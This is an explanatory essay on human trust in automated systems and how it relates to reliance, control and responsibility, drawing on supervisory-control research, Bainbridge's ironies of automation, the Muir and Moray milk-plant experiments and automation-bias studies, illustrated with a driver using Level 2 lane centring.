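# Trust in Automated Systems, and How It Relates to Responsibility and Control

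## What trust, reliance, responsibility and control mean

Trust in automated systems is a person's attitude towards a machine or program that does part of a task for them. Engineers define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Examples include an autopilot, the controller of a chemical plant and an AI program that books travel for its user. Engineers began to study trust in such systems in the 1970s, and psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have since taken up the subject. All four groups worry because people who trust a system tend to watch it less and are then badly placed to step in when it fails, yet they may still have to answer for the failure.

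Ruth drives to work in a car with lane centring, which steers to keep the car in its lane, and adaptive cruise control, which brakes and accelerates to hold a set speed and a distance from the vehicle ahead. The NTSB, which investigates accidents in the US, states in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the driver must supervise such systems, constantly watching the road and the system and staying ready to take over at any moment. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, ranks driving automation from 0 to 5. Ruth's car is at Level 2, which NHTSA's public chart, *Levels of Automation*, summarises as "You drive, you monitor."

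Last week the lane centring let the car drift towards a barrier where roadworks had left two sets of markings, and Ruth has thought poorly of it since. This morning she is late and has a message to answer before nine, so she switches both systems on and picks up her phone. She is delegating the steering, which means she gives the task to something else and depends on the result, but it is less clear whether she trusts the car.

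### Trust and reliance

Researchers have used the word "trust" for beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour, which makes their findings hard to compare. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), separated these uses with a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. For example, Ruth believes that lane centring fails at roadworks. Her attitude, which is her evaluation of what she believes, is wary. She still intends to use the system, and her behaviour is to press the button and look down.

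Lee and See put trust at the second step. They define it as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Reliance, the last step, is the behaviour of depending on the system. On these definitions, Ruth relies on a system she distrusts. Lee and See also mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but don't, because they have no time to engage it or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

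The other widely used definition comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person who trusts, whether or not she can monitor or control them. They had colleagues and managers in mind and limited the definition to parties whom the trusting person perceives as acting with volition, so applying it to lane centring stretches it. They also distinguished trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, or because he has no alternative. Employees may be able to predict that their boss will punish whoever brings him bad news, but they would not trust him with it.

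Mayer and colleagues defined trust as an intention, which comes one step after Lee and See's attitude in the chain. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) combined the two definitions in a simple model. A person weighs how trustworthy the system seems against the gains and losses she expects without it, then decides whether to make herself vulnerable to it. Their example is a commuter who praises her navigation system but stays on her usual route. They call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and use "trust" only for the decision. By that usage, Ruth trusts her car this morning, because she weighed her poor opinion of it against a missed deadline and decided to take the chance. That seems odd, which is one reason to keep "trust" for the attitude, as most research on automation does.

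People's reliance on automation often seems not to match their trust in it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. This correlation compares different people, so one person's reliance could still rise and fall with her own trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI systems invented facts and were weak at mathematics, but used them anyway. One explained that "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". These are self-reports, so they illustrate the mismatch better than they measure it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the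 things besides trust that shape reliance.

A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of behaviour. The review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-question trust scale that McGrath and colleagues published in 2025. Scores on the scale changed when the researchers changed how trustworthy a system was. They also predicted people's intention to rely on the system, but intending to rely on it is not the same as relying on it. Nor can researchers safely infer trust from behaviour. A person who accepts an AI system's advice may have reached the same answer herself, a problem that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) raises for experiments that count agreement as reliance. Similarly, if a log showed that Ruth's car had lane centring engaged for forty minutes, it would not show what she thought of the system.

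Reliance also comes in degrees. The driving study *How Can I Trust You?* divides it into two parts, leaving the automation on and monitoring the road less. The study is about Level 3, where the system drives and the person waits for a request to take over. At Level 2, the regulator allows drivers to leave the automation on but not to monitor the road less, and Ruth has done both.

### Trust to do what

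Philosophers usually treat trust as a three-place relation, in which someone trusts someone or something to do a particular thing. "Ruth trusts her car" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't say what she trusts the car to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a neighbour you would trust to water a plant but not to look after your daughter. Similarly, Ruth might trust the cruise control to keep its distance on a dry motorway but distrust the lane centring at roadworks. She might also distrust the lane centring but trust the carmaker not to sell anything really dangerous, in which case the object of her trust also changes, from part of the car to its maker.

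Some philosophers think "A trusts B" is more basic than "A trusts B to do X". An infant trusts its mother without any task in mind, and we don't analyse love as loving someone for a purpose. These points are fair for people but less persuasive for automation, whose abilities differ sharply from one function to the next. The NTSB found that partial automation has considerable limitations both in detecting hazards and in keeping to its path, so a good record on an open road is poor evidence that a system will detect a stationary vehicle.

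*Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* criticises earlier questionnaires for broad items such as "Overall, I can trust autonomous vehicles", which ignore the driver's duty to supervise. Its own survey covered particular functions and found that trust in these cars depended mainly on how well they handled speed and distance.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. It also depends on the third place, the function the system is trusted to perform, because overtrust (trust above what the system's ability warrants) is always overtrust in some function. A separate dispute is over what can fill the second place, that of the trusted party. Many philosophers reserve "trust" for parties who could betray us, and would say that Ruth can only rely on a car, however well it drives.

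### Control

To control an automated system, a person needs to know what it is doing in time to act, and be able to change what it does. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates the safeguards on partly automated cars, asks for both by saying drivers should keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel or ready to grab it.

Ruth has the power to control the car, since the wheel and the brake work normally, but she lacks the information because she is reading a message. At 110 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 60 metres in a two-second glance. A passenger who spots the barrier has the information but not the power. Facing forwards is not enough to keep a driver informed. The NTSB wants driver-monitoring systems that can tell a real look at the road from a look at a phone held in the same line of sight, and that add up short distractions over a long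 period. Control also depends on having time to use both the power and the information. An alert that sounds when the car is already over the line gives the driver accurate information too late for her to use it.

### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose that Ruth's car now reaches roadworks, follows the wrong markings and hits a parked maintenance van. The question "Who is responsible?" can mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1968 with a story about a sea captain who was responsible for his passengers' safety. The captain got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, but he said the winter storms were responsible. The word has a different meaning each time. Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* sets out the senses that Hart distinguished.

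Causal responsibility is the part a person or thing played in bringing about an outcome. Storms, lane centring, confusing road paint and Ruth's glance at her phone can all have it. It does not imply blame. In Johnson's example, a driver who has a heart attack and runs a stop sign causes the accident but may be entirely blameless.

Role responsibility means the duties that come with a position, such as captain or driver. NHTSA's chart uses the word in this sense when it describes the Level 2 driver as "fully responsible" for driving. It also describes the *system* as "fully responsible" for driving tasks at Level 4, where no human driver is needed, and this can hardly mean that the software deserves blame. Both phrases assign the job of driving without settling who caused a given crash or who should pay for it, although it is easy to read the first as doing so.

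Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame. Legal responsibility means being liable to punishment or to pay compensation, and it can be wider or narrower than moral responsibility. It is wider under strict liability, where a company may owe damages for a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe. It is narrower in much of criminal law. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff, 2009) gives the example of a guest who carelessly knocks over a vase. He is morally responsible for breaking it, but English law convicts him of criminal damage only if he meant to break it or realised that he might.

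Duff also distinguishes having to answer for something from being to blame for it. If I drive into your parked car, I owe you an explanation whether or not I am to blame. If the steering failed on a car I had maintained conscientiously, you may accept that explanation. But if I never had the car checked, the steering failure does not excuse me.

Accountability makes this duty to explain ongoing. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Posting crash figures online does not by itself make a carmaker accountable in this sense, because it does not oblige the carmaker to answer to any particular forum.

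Bovens would accept even mild consequences as a form of accountability, though a weak one. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require safety reports from companies that test automated driving on public roads, and the board's list still marks NHTSA's reply as an "Unacceptable Response". The board can only make recommendations, so the consequence for NHTSA is mostly bad publicity.

### The two conditions for blame

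Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she had enough control over what she did and knew, in the relevant sense, what she was doing. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces these two conditions back at least to Aristotle and finds them at the core of Hart's work. Duff's example of a vase shows how each can fail. If a running child knocks me into the vase, I have no control over what happens. If someone has just put the vase behind a door that I open, I could not have known it was there.

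Control has a narrower meaning in discussions of moral responsibility than in engineering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes it, in part, as the ability to have done otherwise. In engineering, control over an automated system also includes having timely information. A driver who gets no warning therefore lacks control in the engineering sense, while a philosopher might say that she had control but lacked knowledge. Most philosophers treat control and knowledge as separate conditions for responsibility, but some make knowledge a component of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*.

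The knowledge condition is more complicated than it first appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button in a gym and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John would seem to need to be aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might follow and (more controversially) some alternative. If he thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse. But he may have made that mistake because he had thrown away the operating booklet without reading it. Most philosophers accept that ignorance is no excuse when it is the person's own fault.

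They disagree about when it is. One group argues that we cannot choose our beliefs at will, so we can be blamed for ignorance only because of some earlier act, which in John's case was throwing away the booklet. On this view, he is to blame for that act only if he knew at the time that it was wrong and would leave him ignorant. If he gave it no thought, we have to look for a still earlier act, and we may never find one he knew was wrong. The argument could excuse nearly everyone. Its opponents reply that it excuses people who are plainly at fault, such as a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy. Some of them hold that a person can be blamed if they could have become aware of what they missed. The more common standard is whether the outcome was reasonably foreseeable.

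Drivers who never open the manual are in John's position. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, states in its *Level 2 Driver Monitoring Principles* that the driver is "ultimately responsible for the driving task", but it acknowledges that some consumers are confused about their role. If a carmaker's advertising contributed to the confusion, the carmaker is at least partly to blame for the driver's ignorance.

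Ruth has no such excuse, because she knew that the lane centring failed at roadworks and she could have put down the phone. Her distrust counts against her, since a driver who sincerely overtrusted the system could at least plead a mistake.

Her case is easy because the same person knew about the fault, could have taken the wheel and will have to face the police. In a power station, or with software that acts on its user's behalf, these may be different people, and one of the roles may be filled by nobody. After any such failure, three questions therefore need separate answers: what was people's trust in the system based on, who could have intervened in time, and who had to answer for what happened?

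## 1975 to 1996: operators become supervisors, and trust decides who has control

According to Lee and See, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1975 that trust might affect how people use automation much as it affects how they rely on one another. Computers were then taking over the routine work of running factories, aircraft and remote-controlled vehicles. The operators who had done that work now supervised the machines, and engineers wanted to know when operators would leave the automation alone and when they would take back control. Over the next twenty years, researchers described this new job, found serious problems with it, and tested Sheridan's suggestion using a simulated dairy.

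### Supervisory control

Sheridan called the new job supervisory control. A supervisor sets goals for an automatic system, monitors it and steps in when needed. HFES, the professional society for research on how people work with machines, also counts planning the operation and programming the computer as part of the job.

Engineers at MIT tried this in the late 1970s with a mechanical arm, as part of their research on underwater work. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, but remote control was clumsy because the water was often murky and signals were delayed. The engineers therefore gave the arm a computer. To unscrew a nut, the operator guided the gripper onto it, recorded the position and entered commands for a half-turn and a pull. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, so the program repeated the turn. Once the nut came free, the arm stopped and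 the operator regained control. She could also take over earlier by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The wording varies between versions, but the scale usually runs as follows.

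| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if she asks |
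| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person |

Each step up to level 6 reduces the person's power to choose. From level 7 on, the computer acts first, and each step reduces the information she gets about what it did. This scale is separate from NHTSA's levels of driving automation. Ruth's car is Level 2 on NHTSA's scale, but its lane centring steers without asking her, which puts it much higher on Sheridan and Verplank's.

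Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose, though Sheridan replies in his book that it was never meant to. Shneiderman (2020) objects, more basically, that a single scale equates more automation with less human control. He thinks designers should treat the two as separate and aim for a lot of both. The MIT arm supports his view, since it could remove a nut by itself while the operator could stop it at any moment. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that models of this kind describe how operators behave in complex plants, and they want researchers to spend less time on artificial laboratory tasks. The scale is still a convenient way to describe how much a system does, but it doesn't show whether the person overseeing the system can do her part.

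### The ironies of automation

Designers may automate a process because they think operators are unreliable and inefficient. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that operators are still left with the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. She argued that automation makes people worse at both.

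Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill. An experienced operator can move the output of a chemical process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may control the process no better than a beginner. Something has usually gone wrong by the time he takes over, so if the output starts to swing, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he is handling it badly.

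A supervisor also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for this and must act on very little information. The first supervisors could draw on years of manual work, but Bainbridge worried about the next generation, who would never have run the plant by hand.

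Monitoring is difficult even for highly motivated people. Experiments on vigilance, going back to Norman Mackworth's work in the 1940s, had found that such people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Engineers therefore add alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Some managers make operators write down instrument readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that operators see the trend only when it is beyond control.

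Even an attentive operator may be unable to check a computer's decisions. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task" when engineers have installed the computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster. The operator can't follow its reasoning as it happens. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, even though the engineers installed the computer because they thought human judgement was inadequate for these decisions.

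She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she thought the system should do so automatically. If a failure would develop within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the plant. She also rejected using artificial computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. The most reliable plants may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

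Bainbridge drew on examples and other people's studies. She did not test how fast skills fade in a working plant, but her argument doesn't depend on the exact rate. If skill needs practice and automation removes that practice, the two jobs left to the operator conflict.

### Command and responsibility

Bainbridge described the supervisor's job as "very boring but very responsible". Managers still expected the operator to prevent an accident, even though she was losing the skill and knowledge to do it. Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, set out the principle that pilots must remain in command because they are responsible for the safety of the flight. He added that pilots can't command a flight unless they are involved in it and know what is happening. An override switch is therefore not enough, because a pilot who doesn't know what the autopilot is doing has no good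 basis for deciding when to override it.

David Woods, who studied how people solve problems together with computers, pointed out that operators can have responsibility without matching authority. For example, a computer might diagnose a fault in a power station and recommend closing a valve. The operator may accept or reject the advice, so the decision is formally hers. But if she cannot see the reasons for the advice and has no time to make her own diagnosis, she can only guess whether to follow it, and she will still be held responsible for the result.

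Billings's principle is hard to apply to very fast failures. If a reactor needs a response within two seconds, putting the operator in command of that response would make the reactor more dangerous. The plant's owners can then keep command and responsibility together only by not holding her responsible for an action she had no time to take. Slower systems leave more choice. SKYbrary, an online library on aviation safety, describes a long debate among pilots, air traffic controllers and researchers over whether making people supervisors is inherently dangerous. It treats the issue as a question of which level of automation to use and when.

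Pilots and plant operators often decide who has control by switching the automation on or off. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Lee and See mention paper mills where operators rejected the automatic controllers. To find out whether trust explained such decisions, researchers needed a way to measure it.

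### How Muir measured trust

In 1987, the engineering psychologist Bonnie Muir started from two accounts of trust between people. One came from the sociologist Bernard Barber, who analysed trust as three expectations. We expect the natural and moral order to persist, so that physical laws still hold and people still behave decently. We expect people to be technically competent in their roles, such as a surgeon to operate well. We also expect fiduciary responsibility, which means that people with a duty to us will put our interests before their own.

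Her other source was a study of close relationships by the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna. They thought that trust in a partner begins with predictability, when the partner's behaviour has been consistent. It then rests on dependability, a judgement about the partner's character rather than particular acts. Eventually it rests on faith, a confidence that the partner will be caring even in situations where past behaviour is not enough to predict this.

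Muir combined the two accounts in a grid, with Barber's expectations as the rows and the stages of a relationship as the columns. An operator who expects a pump to be competent may have noticed that it usually delivers the right flow (predictability), concluded that it is a good pump (dependability), or become confident that it will cope with conditions she has not yet seen (faith). Muir predicted that trust in an unfamiliar machine would develop in that order.

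In the experiments, operators rated each quality by marking a line 100 millimetres long. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, lists the questions, which she adapted from Muir's work with Neville Moray. The main ones came to this:

| Quality | What the operator rated |
|---|---|
| Competence | How well the pump works and delivers the requested flow |
| Responsibility | How well the pump does its designed task in the system and maintains the system's volume |
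| Predictability | How far she can predict its behaviour from moment to moment |
| Dependability | How far she can count on it to do its job |
| Faith | How well it will cope with other states of the system in future |
| Overall trust | How far she trusts the pump |

For responsibility, the operators rated whether the pump served its purpose in the plant, which differs greatly from what Barber meant. He had in mind a doctor or trustee who could profit by neglecting us and has a duty not to. A pump has no interests to set aside. One way to keep Barber's meaning is to ask whether the machine's designers and owners put the operator's safety before their costs. Jieun Lee reports that Muir defined responsibility as the expectation that human motives are reliable, which fits this reading.

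Responsibility in the questionnaire's sense is still different from competence. Suppose milk enters a vat at 20 litres a second and the operator mistakenly tells the pump to remove 25. A competent pump removes exactly 25, so a vat holding 500 litres is empty in 100 seconds. A "responsible" pump would keep the volume steady. The word is misleading, though, because a pump has no obligations and cannot answer for a failure. A high score is evidence that the pump is well designed, but it doesn't help decide who is to blame for a poorly designed one.

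### The milk plant

Muir and Moray tested these ideas on a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurizes milk. A pump sends raw milk from a main vat to a heater, and a valve sorts the heated milk by temperature. In the version that Jieun Lee rebuilt, milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Hotter milk is burned and discarded, while cooler milk returns to the main vat. The operator controls the heating by hand. She can either type in a flow rate for the pump or switch it to an automatic mode that matches the flow of milk into the system. Her goal is to pasteurize as much milk as possible.

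The researchers then introduced faults. In Jieun Lee's version, which followed the original design, the pump ran exactly as commanded, ran 10 per cent too fast, or varied at random around the target with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. The display likewise showed the true pump rate, a rate 10 per cent too high, or a rate with random errors. Combining the pump and display conditions gave nine plants, and each operator ran all nine four times. This design let the researchers separate the effect of a pump that worked badly from the effect of one that only appeared to work badly.

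Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even a fault that did not affect the plant's milk output. This is understandable, because an operator who sees a small error does not know whether it will stay small.

Operators who came to distrust one function of a component also trusted its other functions less, but they did not extend their distrust to a separate component in the same plant. This is fairly sensible, since two functions of one pump may share a cause of failure. It also supports the view that people trust automation to do particular things, although the operators' distrust spread to the whole component rather than staying with the single function.

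Muir and Moray also found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. When operators distrusted it, they preferred to do the work by hand. At first faith was the best predictor of overall trust, then dependability, and finally predictability, the reverse of what Muir had expected. One possible reason is that new operators have no record of the pump's behaviour to judge it by, whereas couples have usually observed each other for some time before they need faith.

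### Trust minus self-confidence

Trust in an automatic controller cannot fully explain why an operator uses it, because if she turns it off, she must do the job herself. John Lee and Moray therefore added self-confidence to the explanation, defined as her confidence in her ability to control the plant by hand. On their account, she tends to use the automatic controller when her trust in it exceeds her self-confidence, and manual control when her self-confidence is greater.

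Suppose that on her morning drive Ruth rates her trust in the lane centring at 4 out of 10 and her confidence in her own steering at 9. Trust minus self-confidence is −5, which predicts that she will steer. But she wants to answer a message, and she would rate her steering while typing at only 2. The difference is now +2, and she switches the system on, although she still distrusts it. The calculation predicts her choice but doesn't justify it, because she could have restored her self-confidence by putting the phone away.

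In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) reported four experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant. In one, he tested how brief and continuous faults affect trust, and found that the effects of both spread over several trials. According to Jieun Lee's summary of John Lee and Moray's 1992 work, trust fell when a fault appeared and recovered somewhat while the fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level. Perhaps the operators were learning to work around the fault.

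Because trust changes gradually, comparing two ratings at one moment leaves out part of the process. In his second experiment, John Lee used a time-series model, which predicts a quantity from earlier values as well as current conditions. He combined trust and self-confidence with a "bias" for each operator, a general leaning towards automatic or manual control. A much simplified version might look like this:

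automatic use now = 0.5 × automatic use last time + 5 × (trust − self-confidence) + bias

Suppose use is the percentage of time an operator spends in automatic mode, and trust and self-confidence are rated from 0 to 10. With weights invented for illustration, her use on each trial is half her use on the previous trial, plus five times her trust minus self-confidence, plus a bias of 25. If her trust is 8 and her self-confidence is 6, her use is stable at 70 per cent, because 35 + 10 + 25 = 70. A fault then cuts her trust to 4, and on the next trial her use drops to 35 − 10 + 25 = 50 per cent. It then falls to 40 and 35 before settling at 30. She trusts herself more than the controller as soon as the fault appears, but takes several trials to change her habits.

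A second operator gives the same ratings but has a bias of 35. He leaves the controller on 90 per cent of the time at first and settles at 50 per cent after the fault, although he too now trusts himself more.

John Lee's model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers, meaning how much use differed between operators and trials. His third experiment gave similar results under different faults. He also linked the biases to the operators' general attitudes towards automation, which suggests that the biases were not just a way of making the equation fit.

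These figures are high for a model of human choice, but some of the fit comes from self-confidence and lasting differences between people, not from trust. The figures also don't establish that trust caused the choices. People who control a plant by hand get practice, which may raise their self-confidence and lead them to use manual control again. Using automation can reinforce itself too, because, as Bainbridge argued, an operator who leaves it on loses skill. If she notices, her self-confidence falls and she has more reason to leave the automation on, even when she doubts it. If she doesn't notice, she may overestimate her ability when she takes over.

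Workload and management also affect the choice. Bainbridge cites H. W. Sinaiko's 1972 observation that people let a computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, the opposite of what one might expect. Where managers insist on automatic control, as at the plant that ran automatically by day and manually at night, an operator's ratings may matter less than whether a manager is present.

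### Trusted systems get less attention

Trust also affected what operators watched. Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. In his fourth experiment, John Lee studied which information operators used and found that they checked untrusted automation more often. He also found that certain patterns of checking were associated with poor performance, so the order in which operators checked things could matter as well as how often they checked.

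It makes sense for an operator with a doubtful pump and a sound heater to watch the pump, which needs her attention more. But trust removes both parts of control at once, because she hands the task to the controller and also stops collecting the information she would need to know when to take it back. If the controller then fails, she may not find out until the milk has burned. Her trust may also last longer than it should, because she sees little that could correct it.

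Ruth distrusted her lane centring but still looked away from the road because she had a message to answer. Operators in the milk plant had little else to look at, so they could easily check a pump they distrusted. Distrust may make people want to watch a system more closely, but whether they do also depends on what else needs their attention. After 1996, researchers turned to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid or overlook problems it fails to detect, and asked whether making people accountable would reduce it.

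### The plant thirty years later

Researchers cited the milk-plant findings for decades, but for a long time nobody repeated Muir and Moray's test of how trust develops. Jieun Lee eventually repeated it with twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. They trained for an average of almost ten sessions, until they could run the plant well, and then operated its nine versions, some faulty and some sound. Lee excluded three students because they let the main vat run empty and the plant shut down, which left nine students.

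Her students used the automatic pump 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11.67 per cent for Muir's operators. She suggests that people had grown used to automation between 1989 and 2018. Her interviews suggest a more specific reason, which is that the students found manual control difficult and expected the automatic mode to give them better scores, as the trust and self-confidence rule would predict. Three of the nine students used only manual control and another three only automatic, so the true average for similar students could easily be fifteen percentage points higher or lower, but the difference from Muir's result is larger than that.

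*Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), a replication of Muir and Moray's work, found that dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at every stage. After the students first used the automatic pump, their ratings of its dependability accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in overall trust, compared with 45 per cent for faith and 42 per cent for predictability. At the end of training, dependability accounted for 86 per cent, faith for 26 per cent and predictability for 42 per cent. Faith was not the best predictor at first, although it had been for Muir and Moray, and predictability did not become the best predictor later. The paper concluded that designers may want to focus on dependability.

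I would be cautious about that advice. Asking how far you can "count on the pump to do its job" is almost the same as asking how far you trust it. People tend to answer similar questions similarly, which could produce a strong correlation without showing where trust comes from. Faith concerns future situations and predictability concerns moment-to-moment behaviour, so neither is as close to the question about trust. The ratings also overlapped, and at two of the four stages dependability and predictability were so closely related that Jieun Lee had to analyse them separately.

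Muir and Moray had found that competence predicted trust better than responsibility did, but in the replication responsibility accounted for 76 per cent of the variance in overall trust and competence for 62 per cent. Competence was still the better predictor among operators who used only manual control, while responsibility was better among those who used only automatic control. The wording of the questions may explain this. An operator who types in a flow rate can see whether the pump delivers it. One who leaves the pump on automatic requests no particular flow, so he cares whether it keeps the vat at the right level. If the wording is the explanation, the result reflects how operators ran the pump and is not evidence that people had begun to see machines as morally responsible.

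The faults had weaker effects than in the original. Average trust was 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly wrong one, but faults in the pump made no clear difference overall. The students may have missed the pump faults. Nine of the twelve knew something was wrong but could not say whether the fault lay in the pump or the display. The rebuilt plant normally pumped 20 litres a second, whereas the original screen had displayed 80, so a 10 per cent error was 2 litres a second instead of 8 and harder to spot.

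Trust and use were still linked, but more weakly. Across 324 sets of ratings, trust correlated at 0.31 with time in automatic mode and at −0.48 with the number of manual adjustments. The ratings came from only nine people, so they provide much less information than ratings from 324 people would.

Jieun Lee then tried the questions in other settings. Dependability was again generally the best predictor in a driving simulator with a partly automated car, and in another run of the milk plant simulation with engineering students. But faith was the best predictor at the point in training when those students understood how all the plant's parts worked. Lee also notes that predictability was important to professional rail operators, whose mistakes have real consequences. Students in a simulation risk only a bad score, and may not need to know what the machine will do next. So there is fairly good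 evidence that people tend to use automation they trust, but the quality their trust depends on seems to vary with the machine, the operator and the consequences of a failure.

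## 1996 onwards: does making people accountable stop them over-relying?

A pilot or plant operator who will have to answer for a failure seems likely to monitor the automation more closely. In the mid-1990s, psychologists working with NASA began to test this idea by telling some people that they would have to justify their performance and comparing their errors with those of people who were not told this.

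### Misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (1997), by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, gave researchers terms for these failures. "Use" is an operator's decision to switch automation on or off, "misuse" is relying on it too much, and "disuse" is neglecting it when it would help. If Ruth never switched on her lane centring again after last week's scare, even on open motorways where it works well, that would be disuse. Reading a message while it steers is misuse, whatever she thinks of the system.

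Their fourth term, "abuse", applies to designers and managers who automate functions without due regard for the effect on operators, whose job becomes whatever is left over. Bainbridge had made much the same complaint about control rooms. Parasuraman and Riley added that abuse can cause misuse and disuse. For example, an engineer might make an alarm so sensitive that it usually goes off for no reason. The operators learn to ignore it, which is disuse, but most of the fault lies with the engineer. Threatening the operators with an inquiry might make them more attentive, but the alarm would still be too sensitive.

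### Errors of omission and commission

In 1992, Kathleen Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani reported a simulator study in which pilots had to decide which of two engines to shut down. An automatic checklist pointed to one engine, while the ordinary instruments showed that the other was more badly damaged. The wrong engine was shut down by 75 per cent of the pilots using the automatic checklist, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist.

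This is an error of commission, in which someone follows an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it. In an error of omission, someone fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not report it. Automation bias covers both. (Some researchers call the lax monitoring behind it "complacency", though others dispute the word.)

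People miss things even without automation, so an omission may come from ordinary inattention rather than over-reliance on automation. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka described an experiment that separated the two. Eighty students flew a simple simulator on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed marked points on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the map and gauges were always right.

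Each student dealt with 100 events. The aid did not flag six of them, and students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, which the students could have caught by looking at the map or gauges. They followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

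Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. But the aid alone was right on 88 events, so adding a human supervisor gained almost nothing. The students corrected just under half of its twelve failures, but responded incorrectly to nearly as many events that it had got right.

Overtrust doesn't explain this well. The students estimated that the aid caught about 81 per cent of events, when it caught 94 per cent. They underrated it and still relied on it too much, as Ruth does with her car.

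To find out what was going wrong, Skitka gave another 70 students a version of the engine problem on paper. The flight computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. Each student chose between the engines eighteen times, and the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied between choices. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01. Students generally followed the more reliable source, and showed no clear preference when the two were equally reliable.

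She concluded that people make errors of commission mainly because they don't look at the other evidence, not because they look and discount it. Similar studies of a car and a nuclear plant also found no general preference for the computer, but people often preferred doing something to doing nothing. Students answering a questionnaire have plenty of time and don't have to operate a joystick, so the result may not fully apply in a cockpit. It still gives some reason to hope that accountability will work, because getting people to look at a gauge is easier than changing how they weigh what they see.

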